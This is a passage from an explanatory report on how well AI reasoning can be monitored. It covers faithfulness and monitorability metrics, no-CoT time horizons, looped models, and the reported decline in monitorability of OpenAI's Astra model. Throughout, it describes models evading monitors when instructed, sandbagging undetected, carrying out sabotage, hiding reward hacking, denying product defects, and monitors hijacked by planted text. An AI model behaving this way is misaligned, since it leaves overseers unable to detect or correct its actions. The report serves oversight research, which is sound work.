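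They tested this with a measure called faithful@k. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, then faithful@k is the probability that at least one of k responses drawn from the n mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If 5 of 50 responses mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@10 is 69%.

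With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B's score rose to nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-squares hints, drawing more samples made little difference for any of the three models. The score of Qwen-3-32B, a larger model, rose with all three hints, but most with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a pattern of squares, as worth acknowledging.

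The rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Faithful@k rises with k whenever some responses mention the hint, regardless of why the others don't mention it. If the mention rate were the same for every question, a score of 90% at k = 16 would require only about 13% of responses to mention the hint. The flat curves show that the mention rate for the other hints was close to zero, but they don't show why it was so low.

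Errors by the automated judge could also explain some of the increase for the professor hint. In the hand-labeled sample, the judge wrongly flagged about 9 of the 84 transcripts that didn't mention the hint. If it made independent errors at that rate, 16 responses that didn't mention the hint would produce at least one false mention 84% of the time. The judge can't have been that unreliable on metadata and black squares, or those curves would have risen too.

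The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning makes no practical difference to an overseer with a single transcript, because the hint is missing either way. An investigator who distrusts one answer can rerun the prompt 16 times and read every response. This resampling should work fairly well for influences the model sometimes mentions, but it won't help with the black squares.

### What the main scores leave out

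A simple count of mentions doesn't test whether a monitor would notice them, so researchers have developed several other scores. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on two properties:

- **Legibility** is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning. Text in another language scores badly.
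- **Coverage** is whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the model's answer.

They graded only correct answers to difficult problems. On such problems the model presumably needs its written reasoning, and leaving out failed attempts avoids marking a model down for being confused. Dividing the average grade by the maximum of 4 gave these results:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
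|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The grader did detect damage, giving much lower scores when the researchers encoded the text or removed important steps. But these near-perfect scores are compatible with the low verbalization rates, because coverage measures whether the text includes the steps that would justify an answer, whether or not those steps produced it. If a professor's note pointed to the right answer and the model then wrote a complete argument for it, the text could receive full marks without mentioning the note. If the note led the model to a wrong answer, the case would be left out of the average. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how readable reasoning is by default, to complement tests with models that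 try to evade monitoring.

The MonitorBench score tests detection more directly. In each run, a monitor decides whether the reasoning attributes the answer to the hint. But the model would have given some of those answers without the hint, so the monitor shouldn't have to flag all of them. If p₀ is the probability of the target answer without the hint and p₁ is the probability with it, the hint must have caused at least a fraction R of the target answers in the hinted runs:

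R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Monitorability score = min(1, share of those answers that the monitor flags / R)

Suppose the hint raises the probability of the answer from 0.10 to 0.80. In 100 hinted runs, the model gives the answer 80 times, and the hint must have caused at least 70 of these. R is therefore 70/80, or 87.5%. If the monitor flags 60 of the 80, or 75%, the score is 0.75 / 0.875, or 86%.

This calculation assumes that all 60 flags fell on answers the hint caused. As many as 10 might have fallen on answers the model would have given anyway, which would leave 50 of 70, or 71%. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the score is an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers the monitor detects, and derived the matching lower bound. Researchers at OpenAI independently published equivalent bounds in October 2026. The choice of bound can change the conclusion.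 On one set of logic questions, Fu and colleagues found that training raised Qwen3.5-4B's result by 12.45 points using the upper bound but lowered it by 6.22 points using the lower bound.

The MonitorBench score also ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything scores 100%. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* instead uses g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

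The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing gets a combined score of zero. For tests with hints, the true positive rate is the capped score from MonitorBench, and the true negative rate combines the monitor's results with and without the hint.

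| Score | Divides by | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility and coverage | the maximum grade, averaged over correct answers to hard problems | wrong answers, and influences the answer didn't need |
| MonitorBench score | the smallest share of target answers the hint could have caused | false alarms, and hints with no positive total effect |
| g-mean² | harmful cases for one rate, harmless cases for the other | how common harmful cases are |

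G-mean² is designed to exclude how often the model misbehaves. *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that F1, a common alternative, mixes this rate with the quality of monitoring. A better-behaved model could then get a worse F1 score even if its reasoning were just as informative. But overseers who run a monitor need to know how common harmful acts are. A monitor with a true positive rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 99% has a g-mean² of 0.792, as does one with rates of 90% and 88%. If 100 of 100,000 acts are harmful, the first catches 80 and raises 999 false alarms, while the second catches 90 and raises 11,988.

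Researchers also have to decide which hints to score, since a monitor can't detect the influence of a hint that had none. MonitorBench drops questions on which the hint didn't raise the rate of the target answer. With only four runs per condition, this filter is unreliable. If a model gives the target answer half the time with or without the hint, the hint will still appear to raise the rate in 36% of such tests. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) requires a hint to change at least 5% of outputs. The code OpenAI released with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-fitting, which selects questions with one part of the data and scores them with another, so that the chance results that got a question selected don't also affect its score.

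All of these scores also depend on which model is used as the monitor. On the same Qwen3.5-9B transcripts, Fu and colleagues obtained a score of 59.5 out of 100 with Llama-3.3-70B as the monitor and 73.5 with GPT-OSS-120B. Switching monitors changed Qwen3.5-9B's score more than any of their training methods did.

### Reading the reasoning, the actions or both

Evaluators usually compare a monitor that reads the prompt and reasoning, one that reads the actions and final output, and one that reads everything. The comparison shows how much each record contributes to detection. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

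That advantage may be shrinking. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that also reading the actions does not make up for what is missing from the reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, the recall of a monitor that read only its reasoning fell below 11%, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI reports that under such instructions Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and sometimes evaded internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

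OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is generally better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But a drop in flags alone can't establish that behavior improved when monitorability has also fallen. If a monitor catches 56 of an earlier model's 100 harmful acts but only 28 of its successor's 100, the successor will receive half as many flags despite behaving no better. OpenAI's other alignment tests are better evidence, to the extent that they don't rely on the same monitors.

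Letting the monitor read everything doesn't solve the problem for looped language models either. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) told models to hide a hint and found that extra internal loops lowered the score on three of eight tasks, whether the monitor read only the reasoning or everything.

A probe can find information that readers of the text miss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, stopped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at various points in its reasoning and tried to predict whether its response to a harmful request would be unsafe. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe responses, for which guessing scores 50%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, two language models that read the text scored 60.5% and 63.8%, while a probe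 on the activations scored 71.4%. The probe also scored highest on the two other benchmarks. It had learned from labeled examples, which may explain part of its lead, but the result shows that a text monitor can perform poorly even when the information is present in the system.

### What limits any monitor

Mutual information gives a way to separate what the text contains from what a monitor gets out of it. It measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider an ideal monitor that knows exactly how the model behaves and makes the best possible use of the text. They define the uplift as this monitor's accuracy minus the accuracy of an equally ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. If the property of interest is, say, whether a program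 cheats on its tests, then

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I(property; reasoning | prompt))

The term I(property; reasoning | prompt) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property to someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, reading the reasoning can't help the monitor. If it is 0.02 (in units based on the natural logarithm), the uplift can't exceed 20 percentage points. At 0.5, the limit is 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

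Information about the output as a whole sets a looser limit, because it also includes details that have nothing to do with the property:

I(output; reasoning | prompt) = I(property; reasoning | prompt) + I(output; reasoning | property, prompt)

The reasoning might let a reader predict a program's variable names and layout but not whether the program cheats. The left side would then be large, while the term that matters for monitoring would be zero. Informative reasoning is therefore necessary for an uplift but doesn't guarantee one.

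Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. An information gap arises when the monitor can't tell from the reasoning what the model will do, perhaps because the text uses a private code. An elicitation error arises when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew what the output was. The jury that accepted the false claim about null characters made an elicitation error. If the two errors sum to ε, in the same units as mutual information, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal.

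Information gaps and elicitation errors also have different remedies. Using a copy of the watched model as the monitor removes the information gap, since the copy interprets the text exactly as the model does. More computation or clearer instructions can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models because these models are poor at hiding messages in ordinary text. OpenAI has likewise seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning within unrelated text. As examples of elicitation error, Anwar and colleagues cite monitors that accepted misleading rationalizations and monitors hijacked by instructions planted in the text.

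The theory is awkward to apply to tests with hints. Suppose a professor's note makes a model choose B every time, and the model always admits this in its reasoning. An ideal monitor would already know from the prompt that the answer will be B, so the mutual information and the uplift are both zero. Actual overseers don't know how a model will respond to every prompt, so they would find the admission very useful.

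### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Because mutual information depends on how the model writes, training can raise it. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, needs no labeled examples of misbehavior and no monitor. For each prompt, the trainer samples several pairs of reasoning and output, then checks how probable each output is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from the other runs. The reward is

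reward = [log p(output | own reasoning) − log (average p(output | each reasoning))] / output length

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of three other runs on the same prompt. The average is 0.35, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.35), or 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four texts, the reward would be zero. Because the reward compares reasoning from runs on the same prompt, it strengthens the effect of the reasoning on the output. It does not measure a hint's direct effect, which requires two different prompts.

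A model could earn this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model's outputs after a given text can move from the original model's outputs after the same text. They also concentrate the training on the least informative texts.

They tested the method on models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model that wrote code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem, and had learned to hide this from a monitor. Another was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained on synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers. The last column of the table multiplies the rate of misbehavior by the share the monitor missed:

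| Model | Misbehavior per 100 responses | Monitor's recall | Missed per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, before | 86.3 | 1.4% | about 85 |
| Coding model, after, with the limit | 26.6 | 37.4% | about 17 |
| Coding model, after, without the limit | 10.7 | 54.5% | about 5 |
| Customer-service model, before | 55.6 | 39.5% | about 34 |
| Customer-service model, after, with the limit | 24.5 | 93.1% | about 2 |

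Training improved the coding model mostly by reducing cheating, and partly by making the remaining cheating easier to detect. With a cheating rate of 26.6% and the original recall of 1.4%, the monitor would have missed about 26 cases in every 100. Better detection reduced that to 17. In a swap test, the researchers found that the model had mainly learned to write reasoning that the original model would already have followed with correct code.

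Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit, although the version without it missed fewer cheats. Without the limit, false alarms occurred on 20.1% of programs that didn't cheat, compared with 3.9% with it, and the model solved only 20.7% of problems, compared with 48.6%. Multiplying the average true positive and true negative rates gives a g-mean² of about 0.44 without the limit and 0.36 with it, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the less useful model.

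The method also partly repaired reasoning that had become too terse. Training GPT-OSS-120B to write less had lowered its combined grade for legibility and coverage on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss.

It also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, the balanced accuracy of the two text monitors rose to 70.2% and 74.6%, and the probe's rose to 80.2%. The evidence that the reasoning also had more influence on the final answer is weaker. With a cue in the prompt, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's texts containing at least one influential passage rose from 24% to 32%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely and the texts more than doubled in length.

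Fu and colleagues trained models more directly to describe how a hint or other pressure affected them. They compared three methods: imitation of examples written by a copy of the model with extra guidance, reinforcement learning with a monitor, and word-by-word correction of the model's own responses. They tested each method on three models with three monitors. The upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations and the lower-bound score in 26. The largest gain was for Mistral Small 3.2-24B after reinforcement learning, from 45.8 to 76.3 on the upper bound and from 36.6 to 61.6 on the lower.

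In one example, an app collects user data, and the prompt warns that downloads may suffer unless the marketing highlights privacy. The original Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive users, then advertised the app's privacy. After training, it still advertised privacy, but its reasoning connected that choice to downloads. All three monitors flagged every sample after training, whereas before training they had flagged at most one in four.

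The reinforcement learning reward gives a response 4 points if the model does what the pressure encourages and admits why, deducts 2 if only one of these happens, and gives 0 if neither does. On prompts that encourage deception, a model therefore scores higher by deceiving and admitting why than by being honest. A developer could avoid this by rewarding the admission only in comparison with other responses that deceive. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether the gains persist when someone instructs the model to conceal its reasons.

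Monitorability can also improve as a side effect of ordinary training. Xiong and colleagues rewarded two small models for correct answers and found that most of the improvement came within the first 300 steps. Training that included instruction-following tasks generally helped most, while training only on science problems made Qwen3-4B harder to monitor in some tests. As monitorability, measured by g-mean², rose, the models' attention to the prompt tended to increase, and attention from their answers to their reasoning often decreased. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but the pattern suggests that a model's reasoning can become easier to monitor while having less effect on its answers.

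## How much can a model do without writing its reasoning down?

More informative reasoning helps overseers only as long as the model has a use for writing it. Researchers test how much a model needs written reasoning by making it answer without any, and they call what it can still do its no-CoT ability. This ability limits how much of the model's behavior could bypass the written reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much actually does.

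### What a need for text can establish

Suppose an agent checks a company's accounts by matching 300 payments to invoices. It gets the totals right 90% of the time with written reasoning and almost never without it. So when the totals are right, the agent almost certainly did some of the work in the text. Korbak and colleagues want monitoring to rely on this kind of need for written reasoning.

Now suppose the agent also favors one supplier and approves that supplier's doubtful invoices. Recognizing a name takes very little computation, so the preference can take effect in the single run of the network that produces the word "approved". The agent would still need to write to do the task, but its text would contain 300 honest comparisons and no sign of favoritism. A real example is the unmentioned influence of a patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' medical experiment.

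Limits on what a model can compute without a chain of thought therefore limit bypass only when the influence itself needs a long chain of computation. A model can favor one supplier without much computation, but a scheme to move money between many accounts while keeping all of them balanced probably needs a long chain, so a model that can't work it out silently has to write part of it down. Even then, that part might look like ordinary bookkeeping.

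The opposite inference also fails, because a model that can do the accounts without writing its reasoning down may still take its answer from the reasoning it writes. Its bypass share could be high or low, and finding out would require an experiment on the written reasoning and the prompt.

### Measuring silent work in human time

The no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time with no reasoning text. Researchers collect tasks, estimate how long each takes a person, and fit a curve to the model's success rate:

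p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h. With b at 0.55, it would succeed on about 22% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon.

Think Fast, the broadest suite of this kind, covers mathematics, science questions, puzzles, programming and sabotage detection. The model gives a one-token answer in 31 of the task sets and writes something longer, such as a program, in six. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 post by the group behind the suite, puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

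The range is wide because the suite has become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, while the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four. If a model gets nearly everything right, the results can't show how long tasks must be before it starts to fail. The best-fitting curve for Astra's short answers had a horizon of 2.5 hours. But the curve was so flat (b = 0.28) that it implies a 35% success rate on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which is hard to believe of a model that writes nothing down.

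The researchers tried to correct for this by adding ten imaginary task sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. They also tried removing the sets on which Astra had almost no failures. The table compares the results, with medians and intervals from repeatedly resampling the data:

| Data | Best-fitting horizon | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 short-answer sets | 2.5 hours | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to beyond the suite's range |
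| Short-answer sets plus ten imaginary ones | 19 minutes | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| All 37 sets plus ten imaginary ones | 25 minutes | 32 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours |
| Short-answer sets without the saturated ones | 9 minutes | not given | not given |

Changing the number and length of the imaginary failures moved the median from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. One commenter on the post objected that nothing in the data justified assuming complete failure, and thought Astra might well succeed on about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. The commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that any horizon it had would probably be above 8 minutes. That seems the safest reading, because all the methods support the lower end of the range, while the upper end depends on tasks that nobody has run.

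Requiring more reliability makes the horizon far shorter. Astra completes 80% of tasks that take a person about a minute and a half, or one minute without the imaginary sets. The 80% horizon is the better guide to a plan that fails if any step goes wrong, while the 50% horizon matters more when an agent can try many times and needs only one success.

AISI measured the same ability on mathematics alone. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. *Think Fast* cites an AISI mathematics estimate of 30 minutes. Its own median on competition problems was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41, which roughly agrees with AISI's results.

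Contamination could make all these mathematics figures too high. Competition problems and their solutions circulate online, and a model trained on a problem may recall the answer without working it out. Such a model would appear to do 40 minutes of silent reasoning when it had done almost none. Problems written after the model's training ended would give a more trustworthy estimate.

### A jump that came years early

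Think Fast estimates GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes. AISI's highest estimate for any model before Astra was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the Think Fast group, using data from 2019 to April 2026, had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra appears to have reached 30 minutes in September 2026.

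Horizons alone are weak evidence for the size of this jump, because the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to 62 minutes and overlaps Astra's entirely. The raw scores are more convincing. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 task sets, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. These are some of the scores without reasoning:

| Task set | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
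| Cause-and-effect questions | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups, each depending on the last | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Many of the largest gains came on tasks that need several dependent steps. On the lookup task, Astra made no errors even with ten steps in a row, but it still failed most sudoku grids and crosswords. Its horizon on individual task sets ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's actions whether the agent is sabotaging its task. An overseer worried about a particular kind of behavior would learn more from tasks that resemble it than from the overall horizon.

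Readers of the post disagreed about what the figures imply. One argued that even four minutes of silent planning is enough for a model to form harmful intentions, and that an agent can repeat this at every step of a long task. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too short for serious long-term planning against competent monitoring, but found the trend extremely concerning. Whether a model can combine many short periods of silent work into one long plan depends on its architecture.

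### How long a chain can run between words

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation a network can run without passing through text. In a standard Transformer with 48 layers, that chain is 48 layers long, because a later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only as a written token. The model therefore can't keep extending unwritten reasoning from one token to the next indefinitely. An agent could form the same short plan again at every step, but to build a much longer plan, it would have to write down some of its intermediate results.

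Depth counts only steps that depend on one another, but a network can also do more work in parallel. In one experiment, the Think Fast group added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of Astra's prompt as filler and confirmed that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens. Adding 500 filler tokens raised its score on competition mathematics from 77.1% to 89.5%. The filler passed through the same number of layers as the rest of the prompt, so it did not allow a longer chain of dependent steps, but it gave the network more places to compute. Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit in an assistant from 2023.

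Ordinary reasoning text, like filler, gives the network extra places to compute, whatever its words mean. A test that allows no text can therefore underestimate how much a model could do behind text whose content contributes nothing to the answer. But the benefit varied. The same filler raised Astra's score on graduate-level science by only 3.7 points, and ten filler tokens lowered its score on a numerical strategy test by 14.2 points.

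A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, has a greater opaque serial depth because it runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. If it uses some layers once and repeats the others T times, its effective depth is

effective depth = layers used once + T × repeated layers

Ouro-2.6B, an openly available model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs through all of them four times, for an effective depth of 192. With eight loops, the depth is 384. Looping adds no weights, so it can get more performance from a smaller model. But the chain of silent computation still ends each time the model produces a token. A more radical design would pass activations directly from one token to the next, so the chain could grow with the length of the response. Researchers often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

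### What more loops did to monitorability

The October 2026 study of looped models by Wang and colleagues varied the number of loops with the weights fixed. The researchers gave two Ouro models the user's guess at an answer as a hint and told them not to reveal its influence. Going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller model's MonitorBench score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable.

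Neither worse performance nor shorter reasoning seems to explain the drop in monitorability. Across 32 combinations of model, task and instruction, the change in monitorability had a correlation of −0.13 with the change in pass rate and 0.25 with the change in reasoning length. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but with so few combinations a correlation would have to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a modest effect of length could have gone unnoticed.

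The transcripts changed as the number of loops increased. In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops referred to the user's guess throughout and discussed how to arrive at it independently. With six loops, it used the guess to check its work. With eight, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess. It may have done more of the reasoning without writing it down, or it may have followed the instruction better. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure what the models could do without written reasoning at each number of loops.

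Looping alone didn't make a model unusually hard to monitor. Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six unlooped models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the hint, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, compared with 66.2% to 79.3% for the others. Without that instruction, it averaged 81.4%, higher than all six. The models also differed in their data and training, which could easily hide a real effect of looping. The Ouro results are better controlled, but they come from one family of small models, and six or eight loops is more than those models normally use.

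### Astra's depth

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm this caused among safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best known, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

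Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model uses recurrence. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one step. Hashim therefore reads the statement as an argument that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning and that OpenAI has used recurrence cautiously.

If the figure is right, Astra is far from the neuralese design that people feared. But the figure compares Astra with GPT-4, not with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose depth OpenAI has not disclosed. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be more than twice as deep as Sol. A small increase in depth can also bring a large increase in ability, because a model can learn to do more with each layer. Astra's scores without reasoning show that it does a lot with whatever depth it has.

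Some critics think no developer should weaken chain-of-thought monitoring even slightly for the sake of performance, because a norm against doing so is easier to keep if nobody has broken it. That argument doesn't depend on how much Astra's loops contributed to its abilities.

### Better prediction, less need for text

Ordinary improvements in training can also raise no-CoT ability. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

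perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

The sum runs over N tokens of test text. If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Reaching a lower perplexity could well require more silent reasoning. Written text often skips steps. A textbook may state a result without deriving it, for example, and to predict that result, a network must either do some of the missing work internally or have memorized the answer.

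OpenAI's November 2026 study examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect monitorability, using two indirect measures. One was no-CoT ability, or how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought. The study found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve it. The other was how well models can control their own reasoning text, which reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found this control to be low in March 2026. The researchers call both measures imperfect.

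*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without a chain of thought (CoT) after later training. It concludes that lowering perplexity reliably increases the work models can do without verbalizing it, and that architectural changes can add to the effect. The post calls on every leading developer to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done.

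A strong correlation with silent reasoning makes perplexity a useful warning, since developers know it before the later stages of training. The correlation is weaker evidence about what causes silent reasoning, because models with lower perplexity are often larger and have usually learned from more or better data, any of which might increase silent reasoning directly. Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how each model's tokenizer splits it. A series of models from one developer, tested on the same text, would be easier to interpret.

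In its tests of unreleased models, AISI has tracked several of the properties that make models monitorable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's December report, that many such properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, models can do more without a written chain of thought. The team also found that monitors reading only an agent's actions did worse against recent models than against earlier ones, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Overseers therefore can't count on action logs to make up for what the reasoning no longer contains.

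The Institute had warned in May that oversight would probably erode in this way. Its report, *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with experts, who disagreed about whether designs that reason in activations would become dominant. Many of them thought training models to be easier to oversee could become central as models stop needing to write their reasoning down.

### Does capability explain the decline?

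The Stack quotes the system card as calling the decline in Astra's monitorability "substantial". According to another passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decline concerns how much incriminating information the reasoning contains. Misbehavior can pass through text that looks harmless, so the decline doesn't mean that OpenAI measured a higher bypass share.

In its safety overview, OpenAI argues that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because it has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. This is again the argument from necessity, and it becomes less reassuring as no-CoT ability grows, because tasks that once needed a page of written reasoning come to need little or none.

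Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations for Astra's decline. One is general capability. Better models make fewer mistakes and need less text to recover from them, so there is less for a monitor to read. The other is that looping lets Astra do more computation per token. If looping is responsible, a company can protect monitorability by not using it, but if capability is responsible, every company that improves its models will run into the same problem.

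Several results favor capability over looping as the explanation. MonitorBench found that more capable models tended to reveal less about what decided their answers, in a comparison that didn't depend on looping. No-CoT horizons had been rising since 2019, long before Astra. The link with perplexity also supports capability, since pretraining is meant to lower perplexity whatever the architecture.

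But the capability explanation doesn't fit Astra well if it relies on shorter reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* had earlier linked longer reasoning to easier monitoring. If Astra were harder to monitor only because it wrote less, comparing responses of the same length should have removed most of the difference, but OpenAI found Astra less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. Something else must have changed, such as how much work Astra does silently or what it mentions.

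The main evidence for looping is the timing of the gains and the kind of tasks that improved. Astra was several years ahead of the forecast trend, and some of its largest gains were on chains of dependent steps, where extra depth should help most. OpenAI's own study also names some architectural changes as a cause of better reasoning without text. But Pachocki's figure implies a modest increase in depth over GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues found no general penalty for looped models.

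A model's capability doesn't completely determine how easy it is to monitor. Anwar and colleagues made several existing models easier to monitor with further training, so two models of similar ability can differ in how much their reasoning reveals. Their result doesn't show how much either model could do without writing its reasoning down.

Capability and architecture probably both contributed, but outsiders can't determine how much each did. A direct test would compare a looped model with an unlooped one trained on the same data to the same perplexity. If the looped model could do more without text, the architecture would probably be why. If it also revealed less than an unlooped model with the same no-CoT ability, silent computation alone wouldn't explain the loss of monitorability, and developers would have to examine what the rest of its training had taught it to write.

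## How can the bypass share of a deployed system be estimated, and how far can the figure be trusted?

Anyone who can run a model and supply its reasoning can estimate its bypass share for a particular use, whatever makes the model hard to monitor. The calculation is short, and most of the uncertainty comes from choices experimenters make before the first run, above all which causes to vary.

### The procedure

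Suppose a company uses an agent to approve or reject invoices, and its overseers read the agent's written reasoning. An estimate would take these steps:

1. Define an outcome that a program can score. Here it is 1 if the agent approves an invoice that breaks the company's rules, and 0 otherwise.
2. Define the channel. State whether it is the raw reasoning or a summary, and whether the text stops before the agent announces a decision.
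3. List the causes to vary, such as the supplier's name, a manager's note or a warning that payment is late. Prepare each invoice with and without each cause.
4. Have the agent write reasoning for both versions under the settings it has in real use, then run all four combinations of prompt and reasoning. Record how probable the model finds each pasted text.
5. Compute the total, direct and indirect effects and both versions of the share: NDE/TE, which credits any interaction to the channel, and 1 − NIE/TE, which counts it as bypass.
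6. Give an interval for every figure.
7. Report each type of cause separately before averaging.

An average over many invoices does not need the shared random numbers that help to explain a single run. It does need a stated method of averaging, as this invented example shows:

| Type of cause | Total effect | Direct effect | NDE/TE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's note | 0.60 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Supplier's name | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% |

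The two shares average 55%. Dividing the average direct effect by the average total effect gives 30%, because this method gives the stronger cause more weight. Overseers could not tell from either figure that almost all of the supplier's influence bypasses the text.

### How precise is the estimate?

Take the probabilities from the original example, with 400 separate prompts in each condition. The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and its standard error is

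√(0.35 × 0.65 / 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.028

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.195 to 0.305. Using the same 400 prompts in every condition usually narrows the interval, because differences between prompts cancel out. If the hint never moved an answer away from the hinted option, the interval would run from 0.208 to 0.292.

A share is the ratio of two uncertain numbers, so its interval needs a different calculation. Fieller's method tests each possible value r of NDE/TE. If r were the true value, NDE − r × TE would be zero, so the interval contains every r for which the measured difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With 400 separate prompts per condition, NDE/TE is 36% (interval 28% to 43%) and 1 − NIE/TE is 43% (interval 35% to 51%).

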